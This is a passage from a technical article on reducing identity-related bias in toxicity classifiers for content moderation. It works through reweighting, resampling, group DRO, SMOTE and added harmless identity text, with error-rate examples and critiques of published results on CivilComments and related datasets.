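| No balancing | 16.4% | 7.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Equal group sizes | 16.4% | 7.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Class balancing | 60.6% | 40.2% | +2.06 | +2.06 | 0.83 |
| Kamiran-Calders | 11.3% | 11.3% | −0.43 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Cell balancing | 50% | 50% | +1.63 | +2.45 | 0 |

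Class balancing does not change the penalty for mentioning an identity. Neither does making the groups equal in size, because that multiplies the weight of a group's toxic and harmless comments by the same factor. Only the last two methods remove the penalty, and cell balancing also makes the system more likely to flag comments of every kind.

### A worked example

To turn these shifts into error rates, suppose that one number, x, captures everything a model extracts from a post apart from its group. In both groups, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 among harmless posts and another with a mean of 2 among violating posts. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. Neither group's posts are therefore harder to judge. The groups have the CivilComments base rates of 16.4 and 7.9 percent, and the model's input includes each post's group.

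For these two curves, ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] equals 2x − 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags a post when its log-odds are above 0, which happens when

x > 1 − ½ ln[p(g) / (1 − p(g))]

Here p(g) is the group's base rate in the training data after balancing. The false positive rate (FPR) is the part of the harmless curve above this cutoff, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the part of the violating curve below it.

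| Method | Cutoff, identity | Cutoff, no identity | FPR, identity | FPR, no identity | FNR, identity | FNR, no identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1.81 | 2.23 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 42.6% | 59.0% |
| Class balancing | 0.78 | 1.20 | 21.7% | 11.6% | 11.2% | 21.1% |
| Kamiran-Calders | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Cell balancing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

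Equal group sizes would give the same numbers as no balancing.

After class balancing, the system catches far more abuse in both groups. Of every 1,000 posts that mention an identity, it misses 18 violations instead of 70, but wrongly flags 181 harmless posts instead of 29. Again, whether the gap between the groups narrows depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. The ratio of the FPR for posts that mention an identity to the FPR for other posts falls from 2.7 to 1.9, but the difference grows from about 2 to 10 percentage points. For the FNR, the difference shrinks from 16 points to 10, but the ratio grows from 1.4 to 1.9.

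Kamiran-Calders reweighting makes both error rates equal across the groups by moving errors between them. Per 1,000 posts that mention an identity, wrongful flags fall from 29 to 18 and missed violations rise from 70 to 84. Per 1,000 other posts, wrongful flags rise from 12 to 19 and missed violations fall from 47 to 41. Overall accuracy falls only from 92.5 to 92.3 percent. People who write harmless posts about their own religion benefit, but people who are attacked for their religion, who may be the same people, lose some protection.

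Cell balancing also equalises both rates, and the system misses far fewer violations. But it wrongly flags nearly one in six harmless posts in each group, which would be hard to defend if posts were removed automatically.

The other fairness measures change in different ways across the same four models. For the ranking measures in this table, the group is the posts that mention an identity.

| Measure | No balancing | Class balancing | Kamiran-Calders | Cell balancing |
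|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, identity / no identity | 76% / 73% | 45% / 37% | 82% / 66% | 51% / 31% |
| Flag rate, identity / no identity | 12% / 4% | 33% / 17% | 10% / 6% | 27% / 21% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 41% | 78% | 49% | 84% |
| BPSN AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The unbalanced model comes closest to predictive parity, and cell balancing, which satisfies equalized odds, is furthest from it. Chouldechova described this conflict between the two criteria, and here the choice of training weights causes it. Class balancing multiplies wrongful flags several times over but doesn't change either ranking measure, BPSN AUC or BNSP AUC, because it shifts every score by the same constant. Kamiran-Calders reweighting and cell balancing have identical results on both ranking measures despite very different error rates. Both raise BPSN AUC and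 lower BNSP AUC, because removing the identity penalty helps harmless posts that mention an identity but makes some violating ones harder to detect.

Cell balancing does much better on worst-group accuracy here. Without balancing, the model does worst on violating posts that mention no identity, classifying only 41 percent of them correctly, and cell balancing doubles that figure. But it also raises the false positive rate more than fourfold for posts that mention an identity and twelvefold for the rest.

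### If the model can't see the group

All of this depends on the model knowing the group. A model that sees only x has to use the overall base rate of 11.3 percent for everyone, which puts the cutoff at 2.03 in both groups. That gives an FPR of 2.1 percent and an FNR of 51.2 percent, the same rates that Kamiran-Calders reweighting produced. Reweighting such a model by group would change nothing, because it has no identity penalty to remove.

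A text classifier can nearly always detect whether a comment mentions Muslims or women, because those words are in its input. The input usually doesn't include the author's race or religion, but dialect, slang and topic may indicate them. Kamiran and Calders intended their method for models that use group membership in training but not when making predictions. They warn that deleting group membership from the data doesn't always remove discrimination, because other features can carry the same information. The effect of reweighting on decisions about different authors therefore depends on how well the model can infer their group from the text.

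### When one group's posts are harder to judge

Balancing equalises errors in the worked example because the two curves are the same in both groups. Now suppose that violating posts that mention an identity have a mean of 1.5 instead of 2, perhaps because more of them use coded language. After cell balancing, the cutoff for this group falls to 0.75, and its FPR and FNR are both 22.7 percent. Both rates stay at 15.9 percent in the other group. Balancing has removed the effect of different base rates, but a gap of nearly 7 points remains because violating posts that mention an identity are harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

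Raising this group's cutoff back to 1 would lower its FPR to 15.9 percent but raise its FNR to 30.9 percent. No cutoff can equalise both rates between the groups unless the platform accepts worse decisions about the other group. To reduce both kinds of error, the model needs better evidence, which could come from training examples that teach it the coded terms.

Kamiran-Calders reweighting does worse on posts that mention an identity. It would miss 73.4 percent of the violations among them, compared with 51.2 percent among other posts, because a calibrated model's scores seldom reach the flagging threshold when the evidence is weak and violations are rare. An auditor who checked only wrongful flags would miss this problem, since the false positive rate would be 1.7 percent for posts that mention an identity, slightly below the 2.1 percent for other posts.

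Schrouff and colleagues proved a general version of the favourable case. If a model's evidence has the same distribution in both groups within each class, then balancing the data preserves that property, and a model that relies only on this evidence satisfies equalized odds. They tested this by training a model to decide whether handwritten digits were below five. They added a strip of coloured noise to each image, so that colour strongly predicted the answer in the training data but not in the test data. The model trained on these images had an equalized odds gap of 0.54 and an accuracy of 38 percent in its worst group. After they balanced colour against class, the gap was 0.02 and worst-group accuracy was 84 percent. The colour had nothing to do with the shape of the digit, so the model lost no evidence by ignoring it, but differences between groups of people who post online are seldom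 so easy to separate from the evidence.

Han and colleagues compared balancing methods on a messier task, predicting which of 28 professions an online biography describes. For each profession, they measured how much the share of correctly identified biographies differed between women and men, then combined these differences into one figure.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
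| No balancing | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal group sizes | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal numbers of women and men within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal cells | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Equal group sizes barely helped, as the formulas predict. Like Kamiran-Calders reweighting, the third method breaks the link between gender and profession but keeps each profession's share of the data. It closed nearly three quarters as much of the gap as equal cells did and lost less than half as much accuracy. Equal cells also give rare professions the same weight as common ones, which does not in itself improve gender equality. Neither method closed the gap completely, so differences in base rates were probably not its only cause. These results come from biographies, and the same methods gave more mixed results in experiments on real comments.

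### The cost to small groups with high base rates

In the worked example, the two groups were of similar size and shared the adjustment almost equally. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when groups differ in size and share the adjustment unequally. The researchers, at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, focused on medical predictions, where a false negative means a patient who needs care doesn't get it. For each combination of group size and base rate, they ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people. In each simulation, they trained six kinds of classifier on 7,000 people, with and without Kamiran-Calders weights, and tested them on the other 3,000.

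For a logistic regression that includes the group, they showed that reweighting shifts a group's log-odds by

ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p(g) / (1 − p(g))]

where p is the overall base rate and p(g) is the group's own. A large group pulls the overall rate towards its own, so its shift is small. A small group has little influence on the overall rate and may have to move a long way to meet it.

The table shows what happened to the group with the higher base rate when they used logistic regression.

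| Size of the higher-rate group | Base rates | Log-odds shift | Rise in its FNR | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed FNR gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 13.5% and 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% of people | 13.5% and 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
| 80% of people | 10% and 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

When the higher-rate group was the minority, reweighting raised its FNR from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. The FNR gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about 74 percent of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. In a population of 10,000, the minority would have roughly 16 more missed cases and the majority roughly 17 fewer, so reweighting mostly shifted misses from the majority to the minority.

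Reweighting raised the minority's FNR by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points across the six classifiers, which included a small neural network. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase. The result was worse than a transfer for the decision tree, which had almost no FNR gap before reweighting (0.3 points) and a gap of 4.3 points afterward, with the minority worse off.

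In the *WILDS* test data, 31.5 percent of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with about 11.3 percent of all comments. Suppose an engineer uses Kamiran-Calders weights to balance comments that mention Black people against all others, and the curves from the worked example apply. By the same arithmetic, the shift would be −1.28, five times as large as in the simulation. The FNR for these comments would rise from 27 to 51 percent, and the FPR would fall from about 8 to 2 percent. Per 1,000 such comments, 76 more toxic ones would stay up and 42 fewer harmless ones would be flagged.

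Those 42 comments matter, but the study gives them little attention because its medical framing puts the focus on false negatives, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal. In moderation, a group whose harmless posts the system keeps removing might welcome the trade. But the people deciding should know they are making one, especially if they adopted reweighting to protect that group from abuse.

The simulation is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about the size of the effect on a real platform. Ionescu and colleagues generated the data from a simple formula in which the other features were unrelated to group membership. They gave the classifiers the group as an input, used a single threshold of 0.5 and considered only two groups. A moderation model that has to infer an author's group from dialect could respond less predictably. They also didn't test intersecting groups, such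 as Muslim women, where small numbers could produce more extreme weights.

Their labels were also always correct, which matters for judging whether the shift does harm. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If doctors screen mothers from ethnic minorities less often, they will record fewer cases among them, and the minority's base rate will seem lower than it is. Reweighting then raises the minority's predicted risk, which may partly correct the undercount. Something similar could happen on a platform whose raters overlook abuse of a particular group. The formula produces the same shift whether the recorded difference in base rates is real or comes from the labelling, so an engineer has to find out which is true before deciding to remove the shift.

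## Choosing how to balance: removing, repeating or weighting examples

Once an engineer has chosen how much influence each cell should have, they can remove common examples, draw rare ones more often, or give rare ones more weight in the loss. These methods would all produce the same model with unlimited data, but on a real dataset the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of what to balance. In one experiment on CivilComments, two ways of balancing the same two classes differed by 16 percentage points in worst-group accuracy.

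### Why methods that should agree don't

Let s(c) be the share of training examples in cell c, and L(c) the model's average loss over all posts that could belong to that cell. Ordinary training minimises the sum of s(c) × L(c) over the cells. Removing or repeating examples changes s(c), and weighting multiplies it. If all three methods give each cell the same final share, they give the same sum, and the same model minimises it.

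Nobody knows L(c) in practice, so training uses the average loss on the available examples instead, and repeating a comment adds no new ones. Suppose an engineer balances the classes in CivilComments by drawing toxic comments more often, and draws 269,038 comments per epoch (one round of training), the same number as in the training set. Each epoch then draws each toxic comment 4.4 times on average and each harmless one 0.56 times. After 20 epochs, the model has been trained on each toxic comment about 88 times. By then a large model may recognise individual comments from accidental details, such as a misspelt name, and its loss on them is then so close to zero that multiplying it by eight has almost no effect.

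Removal avoids this repetition but discards information, and it can shrink an already small group of comments within the common class. Suppose 400 harmless training comments mention Sikhs. If the engineer removes harmless comments at random until the classes are equal, the model will learn from only about 51 of those 400, but from every toxic comment that mentions Sikhs.

### Memorising the exceptions

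Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied why large models handle repeated or heavily weighted examples badly. To illustrate their explanation, suppose a training set has 500 violating and 500 harmless posts, and the word "gay" appears in 475 of the violating posts and 25 of the harmless ones. A model that relies on the word alone gets 50 posts wrong, while one that relies on what the post expresses might get 100 wrong, because that evidence is noisier.

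A large enough model can fit all 1,000 posts whether it relies on the word or the content, by memorising the posts its main rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training tends towards the solution that needs less memorising, which here is relying on the word. The system would then flag a new harmless post containing "gay", because that post isn't one of the 25 it memorised. Giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change how many there are. But if the engineer removes posts until each of the four cells has 25, the word gives the wrong label for 50 of the remaining 100 posts and the content for only 10, so relying on the content takes less memorising.

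Their experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, fit this account. The networks had to detect blond hair, and few of the men in the photographs were blond. When every cell was weighted equally, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the images in its worst cell. The largest networks, which fitted the training data perfectly, misclassified more than 60 percent. When the researchers removed images until the cells were equal in size, keeping only 3.4 percent of the data, a large network's error in the worst cell was 15.1 percent. Its average error was 11.1 percent, about the same as the smallest network's 11.3 percent.

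In the extreme case, weighting examples has no effect on the boundary a model eventually reaches. Earlier proofs that Sagawa and colleagues build on show this for logistic regression when it can separate the training classes perfectly and nothing penalises large parameters. The final boundary then depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights.

The misleading correlation is weaker in comments than in these photographs. Only 16.4 percent of the CivilComments training comments that mention an identity are toxic, so a model can't classify comments well by relying mainly on the mention.

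### Seven methods on the same comments

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven training methods on CivilComments by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, for up to seven epochs. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and ran each combination five times. They kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data (labelled examples held back from training).

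| Method | Group labels needed in training? | Training comments available | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | No | 269,038 | 61.3% |
| Class balancing by removal | No | 61,030 | 51.2% |
| Class balancing by repeated drawing | No | 269,038 | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 269,038 | 67.8% |
| Cell balancing by removal | Yes | 50,924 | 71.8% |
| Cell balancing by repeated drawing | Yes | 269,038 | 72.0% |
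| Group DRO | Yes | 269,038 | 69.9% |

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of the cells' average losses. In practice, it does this by shifting weight during training towards the cells where the model is doing worst. If the four losses are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, cell balancing tries to reduce their average, 0.45, while group DRO concentrates on reducing the 0.9. On these comments, a statistical test found no significant difference among the three methods that use group labels, so group DRO's added complexity brought no clear benefit.

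*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) looks for difficult examples without group labels. It trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, repeats them several times and trains a second model on the enlarged set. On CivilComments, the first model's mistakes included 96.9 percent of the examples in the worst cell. But only 7.8 percent of the mistakes came from that cell, and the method did no better than class balancing by repeated drawing. Most of the mistakes were probably missed toxic comments, so repeating them would have amounted to class balancing.

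Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how these gains affect people who post harmless comments. Liu and colleagues also reported average accuracy, which was 92.6 percent without balancing and 88.9 percent with group DRO, a difference of 37 more mistakes per 1,000 comments. Given its purpose, group DRO is unlikely to have missed more toxic comments, so it probably wrongly flagged at least 37 more harmless ones.

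Balancing classes by removing examples scored lowest, 10 points below no balancing. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it and suggest that random removal may leave out the smallest cells. That explanation fits CivilComments poorly. Balancing classes by removal keeps roughly 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity, only slightly fewer than the 12,731 kept when balancing cells by removal. Yet balancing cells scored 20 points higher with less data overall.

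Unlike class removal, cell removal also breaks the link between identity and toxicity. But class balancing by repeating examples leaves the link in place and still reached 67.5 percent. Perhaps losing most of the harmless comments does more damage when the link remains, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Choosing settings needs group labels

Every score in the table depends on group labels, even for methods that train without them, because Idrissi and colleagues used the labels to choose settings and stopping points. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 points (cell removal) and 24 points (class removal), averaged over four datasets. If only 11 percent of comments are toxic, a model that leaves more comments up can have a higher average accuracy, so choosing by that average tends to undo the balancing. Liu and colleagues also found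 that worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice on CelebA was 81.1 percent when settings were chosen using group labels and 40.6 percent when they were chosen by average accuracy.

Some methods are also much more sensitive to their settings than others. On CivilComments, the five best combinations of settings scored from 52.6 to 68.3 percent for class balancing by repeated drawing, and from 71.4 to 72.0 percent for cell balancing by repeated drawing. A team that balanced the classes and tried only one or two settings could easily end up with a worse model than it started with.

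Labelling groups in a validation set takes less work than labelling them in the whole training set, and Liu and colleagues tested how small the validation set can be. Cutting the CelebA validation set to 993 images did no harm. But the full set of 19,867 images has only 182 blond men, so the smaller one had about nine, and one more mistake would have lowered accuracy on that group by 11 points. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, cutting the validation set to about 60 images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 76.0 percent. The number of examples in the smallest group matters more than the size of the whole validation set.

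### What happens when training runs longer

Few teams try 50 settings for every model. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on CivilComments for 20 epochs, using one standard configuration and no early stopping. When they balanced the classes by repeating examples or weighting the loss, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. They conclude that without extensive tuning, either technique can end up no better than no balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the smallest group in the rare class, which here is toxic comments that mention no identity.

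Idrissi and colleagues, by contrast, gained six points from repeated drawing. LaBonte and colleagues state that both papers define groups by the same four cells, so training length probably explains most of the difference. (Liu and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups, so their worst-group scores aren't comparable.) The best class-balanced runs in the earlier paper stopped after about four epochs, when the model had trained on each toxic comment about 19 times, compared with 88 times over 20 epochs. Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping also makes repeated drawing more like removal. After one epoch of class-balanced draws, the model has trained on only about 43 percent of the harmless comments.

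The two papers also disagree about class removal. LaBonte and colleagues found it useful in some datasets and argue that the result depends on whether the common class contains a very small cell.

- In Waterbirds, land birds are the common class, and only 184 of the 3,682 training pictures of them have water in the background. Class removal cuts the 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell.
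- In CelebA, people who aren't blond are the common class, and 48 percent of them are men. Class removal leaves plenty of both sexes, and it gave the best result of any method they tried.

In CivilComments, 38 percent of harmless comments mention an identity, so under this rule class removal should be fairly safe. That makes the 51.2 percent in the earlier paper harder to explain. The rule also depends on how finely an engineer defines groups. Many harmless comments mention some identity, but only a few hundred of them may be about a particular religion.

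LaBonte and colleagues then combined the two techniques. They removed harmless comments until there were three for every toxic one, then drew from the remaining comments so that each batch was balanced on average. This keeps about 91,500 harmless comments, compared with 30,515 under full removal, and draws each toxic comment three times as often as each harmless one, compared with nearly eight times under repeated drawing alone. The mixture reached 77.6 percent worst-group accuracy, better than removal, repeated drawing or weighting alone. It used no group labels in training but still scored higher than the 72.0 percent that Idrissi and colleagues got from cell balancing, though the two papers trained their models differently.

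The mixture also did well when group labels weren't used in validation. When the researchers chose by accuracy on whichever of the two classes had the lower accuracy, they arrived at the same three-to-one ratio. That is encouraging for platforms that can't label groups, but the researchers chose only among balancing methods and ratios, with every other setting fixed. Accuracy by class also can't show whether a system treats one group's harmless posts worse than another's.

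### Larger models

BERT is much smaller than current large language models, which may respond differently to the same balancing. The nearest evidence comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who repeated their experiments with five versions of BERT, from 4.4 million to 109 million parameters. Larger versions generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the balancing method was suitable. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, greater size made no difference or lowered that accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

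This partly agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, whose large image networks did badly with weighting and well with removal. A platform that moves to a bigger model shouldn't assume its old balancing method still works, because a technique that was harmless in a small model may let a larger one memorise training examples.

### Same target, different technique

Han and colleagues, who predicted professions from biographies, used two techniques in their main comparison. The figures for balancing within professions came from removing biographies, and those for equal group sizes and equal cells came from weighting. The full results report the two techniques separately.

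| What becomes equal | Weighting: accuracy / gap | Removal: accuracy / gap | Biographies left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no balancing) | 82.3% / 16.0 | 82.3% / 16.0 | 257,000 |
| Numbers of women and men overall | 82.3% / 15.6 | 82.1% / 15.9 | 237,000 |
| Numbers of women and men within each profession | 75.7% / 13.9 | 79.4% / 9.7 | 37,000 |
| All cells | 74.7% / 7.4 | 66.1% / 10.9 | 5,000 |

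No technique makes up for choosing the wrong balancing target. Equalizing group sizes left the gap almost unchanged, whether by removing examples or weighting them. For the other two targets, the better technique depends on how much data removal leaves. To balance 28 professions and two genders, removal must cut all 56 combinations to the size of the smallest, which leaves only about 90 biographies in each. Weighting keeps the full dataset and does better on both measures in this case.

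Removing examples to balance within professions leaves 37,000 biographies and is better on both measures. This result doesn't follow from the formulas for the weights, and Han and colleagues don't explain it. It is a reason to test a target with more than one technique before rejecting it, since someone who had tried only weighting would have concluded that balancing within professions lowers accuracy by nearly seven points and improves equality only slightly.

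### Inventing new examples

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), published in 2002, creates rare examples instead of reusing them. It takes an example x from the rare class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours z in the same class, and places a new example at a random point between them:

new example = x + λ(z − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

Suppose one abusive account is 10 days old and posts 40 times a day, and another is 30 days old and posts 60 times a day. With λ at 0.5, SMOTE generates a third account that is 20 days old and posts 50 times a day.

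SMOTE suits tables of numbers like these, but it can't interpolate directly between two sentences. For text, an engineer would have to interpolate between the vectors that a language model computes from posts, and nobody could read the result to check that it is still abusive. SMOTE also has a poor record on data with many dimensions, and BERT's vectors have 768 numbers each. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which SMOTE worked less well on such data than random removal for most classifiers.

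Even for tables, their review finds little reason to prefer SMOTE to simpler methods. Of 69 papers that proposed a method, 68 reported their own as the best overall. In the reviewers' own benchmark, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5 percent of comparisons on a measure that combines the shares of each class classified correctly at one threshold, but in only 49.7 percent on AUC. With stronger models, class weights did about as well as SMOTE, and tuning the threshold on unbalanced data did better on the first measure. SMOTE therefore seems to work mainly by moving the threshold, much as class balancing does. It lowered the AUC of TabPFN-3.5, a recent model trained in advance to classify new tables, by a median of 0.017.

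Intharah and colleagues regard the effect of oversampling on fairness as unsettled. They searched a medical database and found five studies, all in health care, that compared disparities between groups both with and without oversampling. Four reported smaller disparities with oversampling, and one had mixed results. The reviewers add that oversampling distorts predicted probabilities and could make disparities worse if it distorts them more for one group than another.

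Their warning about test data applies to every kind of repetition: the test data has to be set aside before any examples are repeated. They estimate that 37 percent of applications resample the whole dataset first. If an engineer copies a toxic comment eight times and then splits the data at random, copies will probably land in both the training and test data, and memorising them will raise the model's test score.

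### When violations and a group are both rare

Training data often contains few violations overall and few examples from one group. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, studied this "double imbalance" in bank fraud, using artificial records modelled on real ones. Of 900,000 training records, 1.1 percent were fraudulent, 4.3 percent belonged to customers aged 50 or over, and only 1,332 records fell into both categories.

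Balancing the age groups without balancing the classes did not help. Four of the five methods tested still flagged no fraud. Once the classes were equal, all five detected fraud, whether or not the age groups were equal too. When fraud is this rare, few records reach a threshold of 0.5, so lowering the threshold might have solved the problem without any balancing.

Their figures make the balanced models look better than they would be in use. For logistic regression they report 76 percent of fraud caught, 76 percent accuracy and 77 percent precision. That precision is possible only if about half of the test records are fraudulent. At the real rate of 1.1 percent, the same error rates give a precision of about 3 percent.

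Yalcin and colleagues then searched for a partial balance, varying how close they brought group sizes, class sizes and base rates to equality. The best mix differed between models. On a small test set, the share of older customers flagged divided by the share of younger ones was between 0.93 and 1.01, which is close to demographic parity. On a larger test set, the ratio for the same models fell to between 0.51 and 0.78. The researchers call this deterioration acceptable, but it suggests that the search had fitted random variation in the small test set. That set had 1,000 records, so it would have held about 43 older customers, of whom one or two had committed fraud.

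The target was also doubtful. Older customers in this data commit fraud 3.5 times as often as younger ones, so a perfect detector would flag them 3.5 times as often. At a ratio of 0.51, the system flagged them about half as often, so it probably missed much more of their fraud. A moderation team that searches for the best mix should measure error rates in each group, using a separate test set with enough violations from every group to make those rates reliable.

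### A short guide

The easiest starting point is a model trained on the unbalanced data, with a tuned threshold. If that isn't enough, the choice of balancing method depends mostly on which labels the team has and how small its smallest cell is.

| Situation | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The only aim is to catch more violations | A lower threshold | More wrongful flags in every group |
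| No group labels in training, and no group is rare among harmless posts | Removing some harmless posts, then drawing balanced batches | A ratio that suits one dataset may not suit another |
| No group labels in training, and some groups are rare among harmless posts | Drawing violating posts more often, with early stopping | The model memorises the repeated posts |
| Group labels, and thousands of posts in the smallest cell | Cell balancing by removal | The model sees less variety in harmless posts |
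| Group labels, but only dozens or hundreds of posts in the smallest cell | Cell weights with early stopping, while collecting more posts | A few unusual posts dominate the cell |
| Account data in tables | Class weights, with SMOTE only if it beats them | Gains that come only from a moved threshold |

For every row, the team should choose settings and decide when to stop training based on the error rates in each cell of a group-labelled validation set. If the team can label only a few thousand posts by group, those posts are best used in this validation set.

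## Adding harmless posts that mention identity groups

If very few of a team's harmless training posts contain the word "gay", the team can collect or write more that do, instead of rebalancing the posts it has. Jigsaw did this for Perspective, and Twitter tried a similar fix on a model that limited the reach of abusive tweets.

### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Slides on Jigsaw's work, published by the conference organiser Data Council, list some early toxicity scores. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

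*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced such scores to the training data, comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) counted 868 comments containing "gay" in the same dataset. Of these, 57.4 percent were toxic, compared with 9.6 percent of all comments. A model that relied on that word alone would give the festival notice a score of 0.57.

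More harmless examples would weaken the link. If a word appears in T toxic comments and H harmless ones, and the overall toxic share is p, the number of harmless comments to add is

T / p − (T + H)

The word "gay" appears in about 498 toxic comments and 370 harmless ones, so the dataset would need about 4,300 more harmless comments containing it, nearly twelve times as many as it has. The word alone would then be no help in predicting whether a comment is toxic. Kamiran-Calders reweighting is meant to achieve the same result.

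Like reweighting, adding harmless posts can make the system miss real attacks. Suppose a comment contains "gay" and a phrase that is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and the two clues are independent. Adding the posts lowers the probability that the comment is toxic from 80 percent to 24 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the system stops flagging the festival notice, but it also stops flagging a mildly worded attack on gay people. New examples may reduce this problem in a way that weights can't, because the model can learn from them which other words surround "gay" in harmless posts.

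### Passages from Wikipedia articles

Harmless comments that mention identity groups were too scarce to collect easily, so Dixon and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They had 1,000 of these passages labelled, and 99.5 percent were non-toxic. They added 4,620 passages to 127,820 labelled comments, focusing on the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic comments.

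They also balanced the data within each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the added passages had been long, the model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and kept flagging it in short ones.

As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. These sentences used the same phrases with about 50 different identity terms. For each term, they measured how far its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) were from the overall rates. The published figures are totals, apparently over all terms and all ten runs, so the table shows those totals divided into an approximate average gap per term.

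| Added text | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, artificial sentences | Average FPR gap | Average FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.952 | 15 points | 7 points |
| Random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 16 points | 7 points |
| Passages with identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 11 points | 6 points |

The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from what the chosen passages contained. Adding the chosen passages barely reduced performance on ordinary comments, but more than two thirds of the gap in false positive rates remained.

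The FNR result is only partly reassuring, because the toxic test sentences were blunt, such as declarations of hatred for everyone in a group. A model can recognise these without treating the identity term as evidence. It is more likely to miss veiled attacks once it stops using the term this way, but the test included none. Dixon and colleagues also set a new threshold for each model, at the point where its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. A platform that retrained its model but kept its old threshold might get different results.

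### Perspective before and after the fix

Jigsaw later used this method in Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared version 1 with version 6. On artificial sentences, BPSN AUC rose sharply for the worst-affected terms. This measure is low when harmless posts about a group score higher than violating posts about others. The last two columns show how often a harmless sentence with the term scored higher than a harmless sentence with another term, which would be 50 percent if the term made no difference.

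| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Outscored other harmless sentences, version 1 | Outscored other harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | about 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

A harmless sentence containing "homosexual" got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group 57 percent of the time in version 1 and 9 percent of the time in version 6. But harmless sentences containing "gay" still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences, so a platform that flags posts at a low score could flag them more often.

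On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, and the change across comments of all lengths was much smaller. Jigsaw had added no harmless text about Black or Asian people, and scores for comments about them did not improve.

Other parts of Perspective may have changed between the two versions, so the comparison alone can't prove that the added text caused the improvement. But the pattern supports that explanation, because Jigsaw had added the most text for short comments. It also suggests that the benefit doesn't extend far beyond the words and comment lengths a team chooses to balance.

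### Balancing four cells with generated comments

In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, three Stanford researchers added new examples to CivilComments data and balanced the cells. They wrote templates for toxic comments and for harmless comments that mention an identity, filled in identity terms, and used software to paraphrase the results, changing "this issue is important to me" to "this problem is significant to me", for example. They then repeated or removed comments until each of the four cells had 50,000.

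Their best model was a two-layer neural network that took word frequencies as input. After rebalancing, its reported AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The paper also reports an FPR and an FNR for comments that mention an identity and for the rest, but these figures can't be actual false positive and false negative rates. With an FPR of 3 percent and an FNR of 8 percent, 97 percent of harmless comments would score below the threshold and 92 percent of toxic ones above it. The toxic comment would then score higher in at least 0.97 × 0.92, or 89 percent, of toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC couldn't be 0.76.

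The figures make sense if the researchers divided each kind of error by all the comments in the group. Toxic comments make up 14.9 percent of those that mention an identity and 6.8 percent of the others, so the true rates can be estimated. The last two columns show these estimates, which don't appear in the paper.

| | Reported before | Reported after | Reconstructed before | Reconstructed after |
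|---|---|---|---|---|
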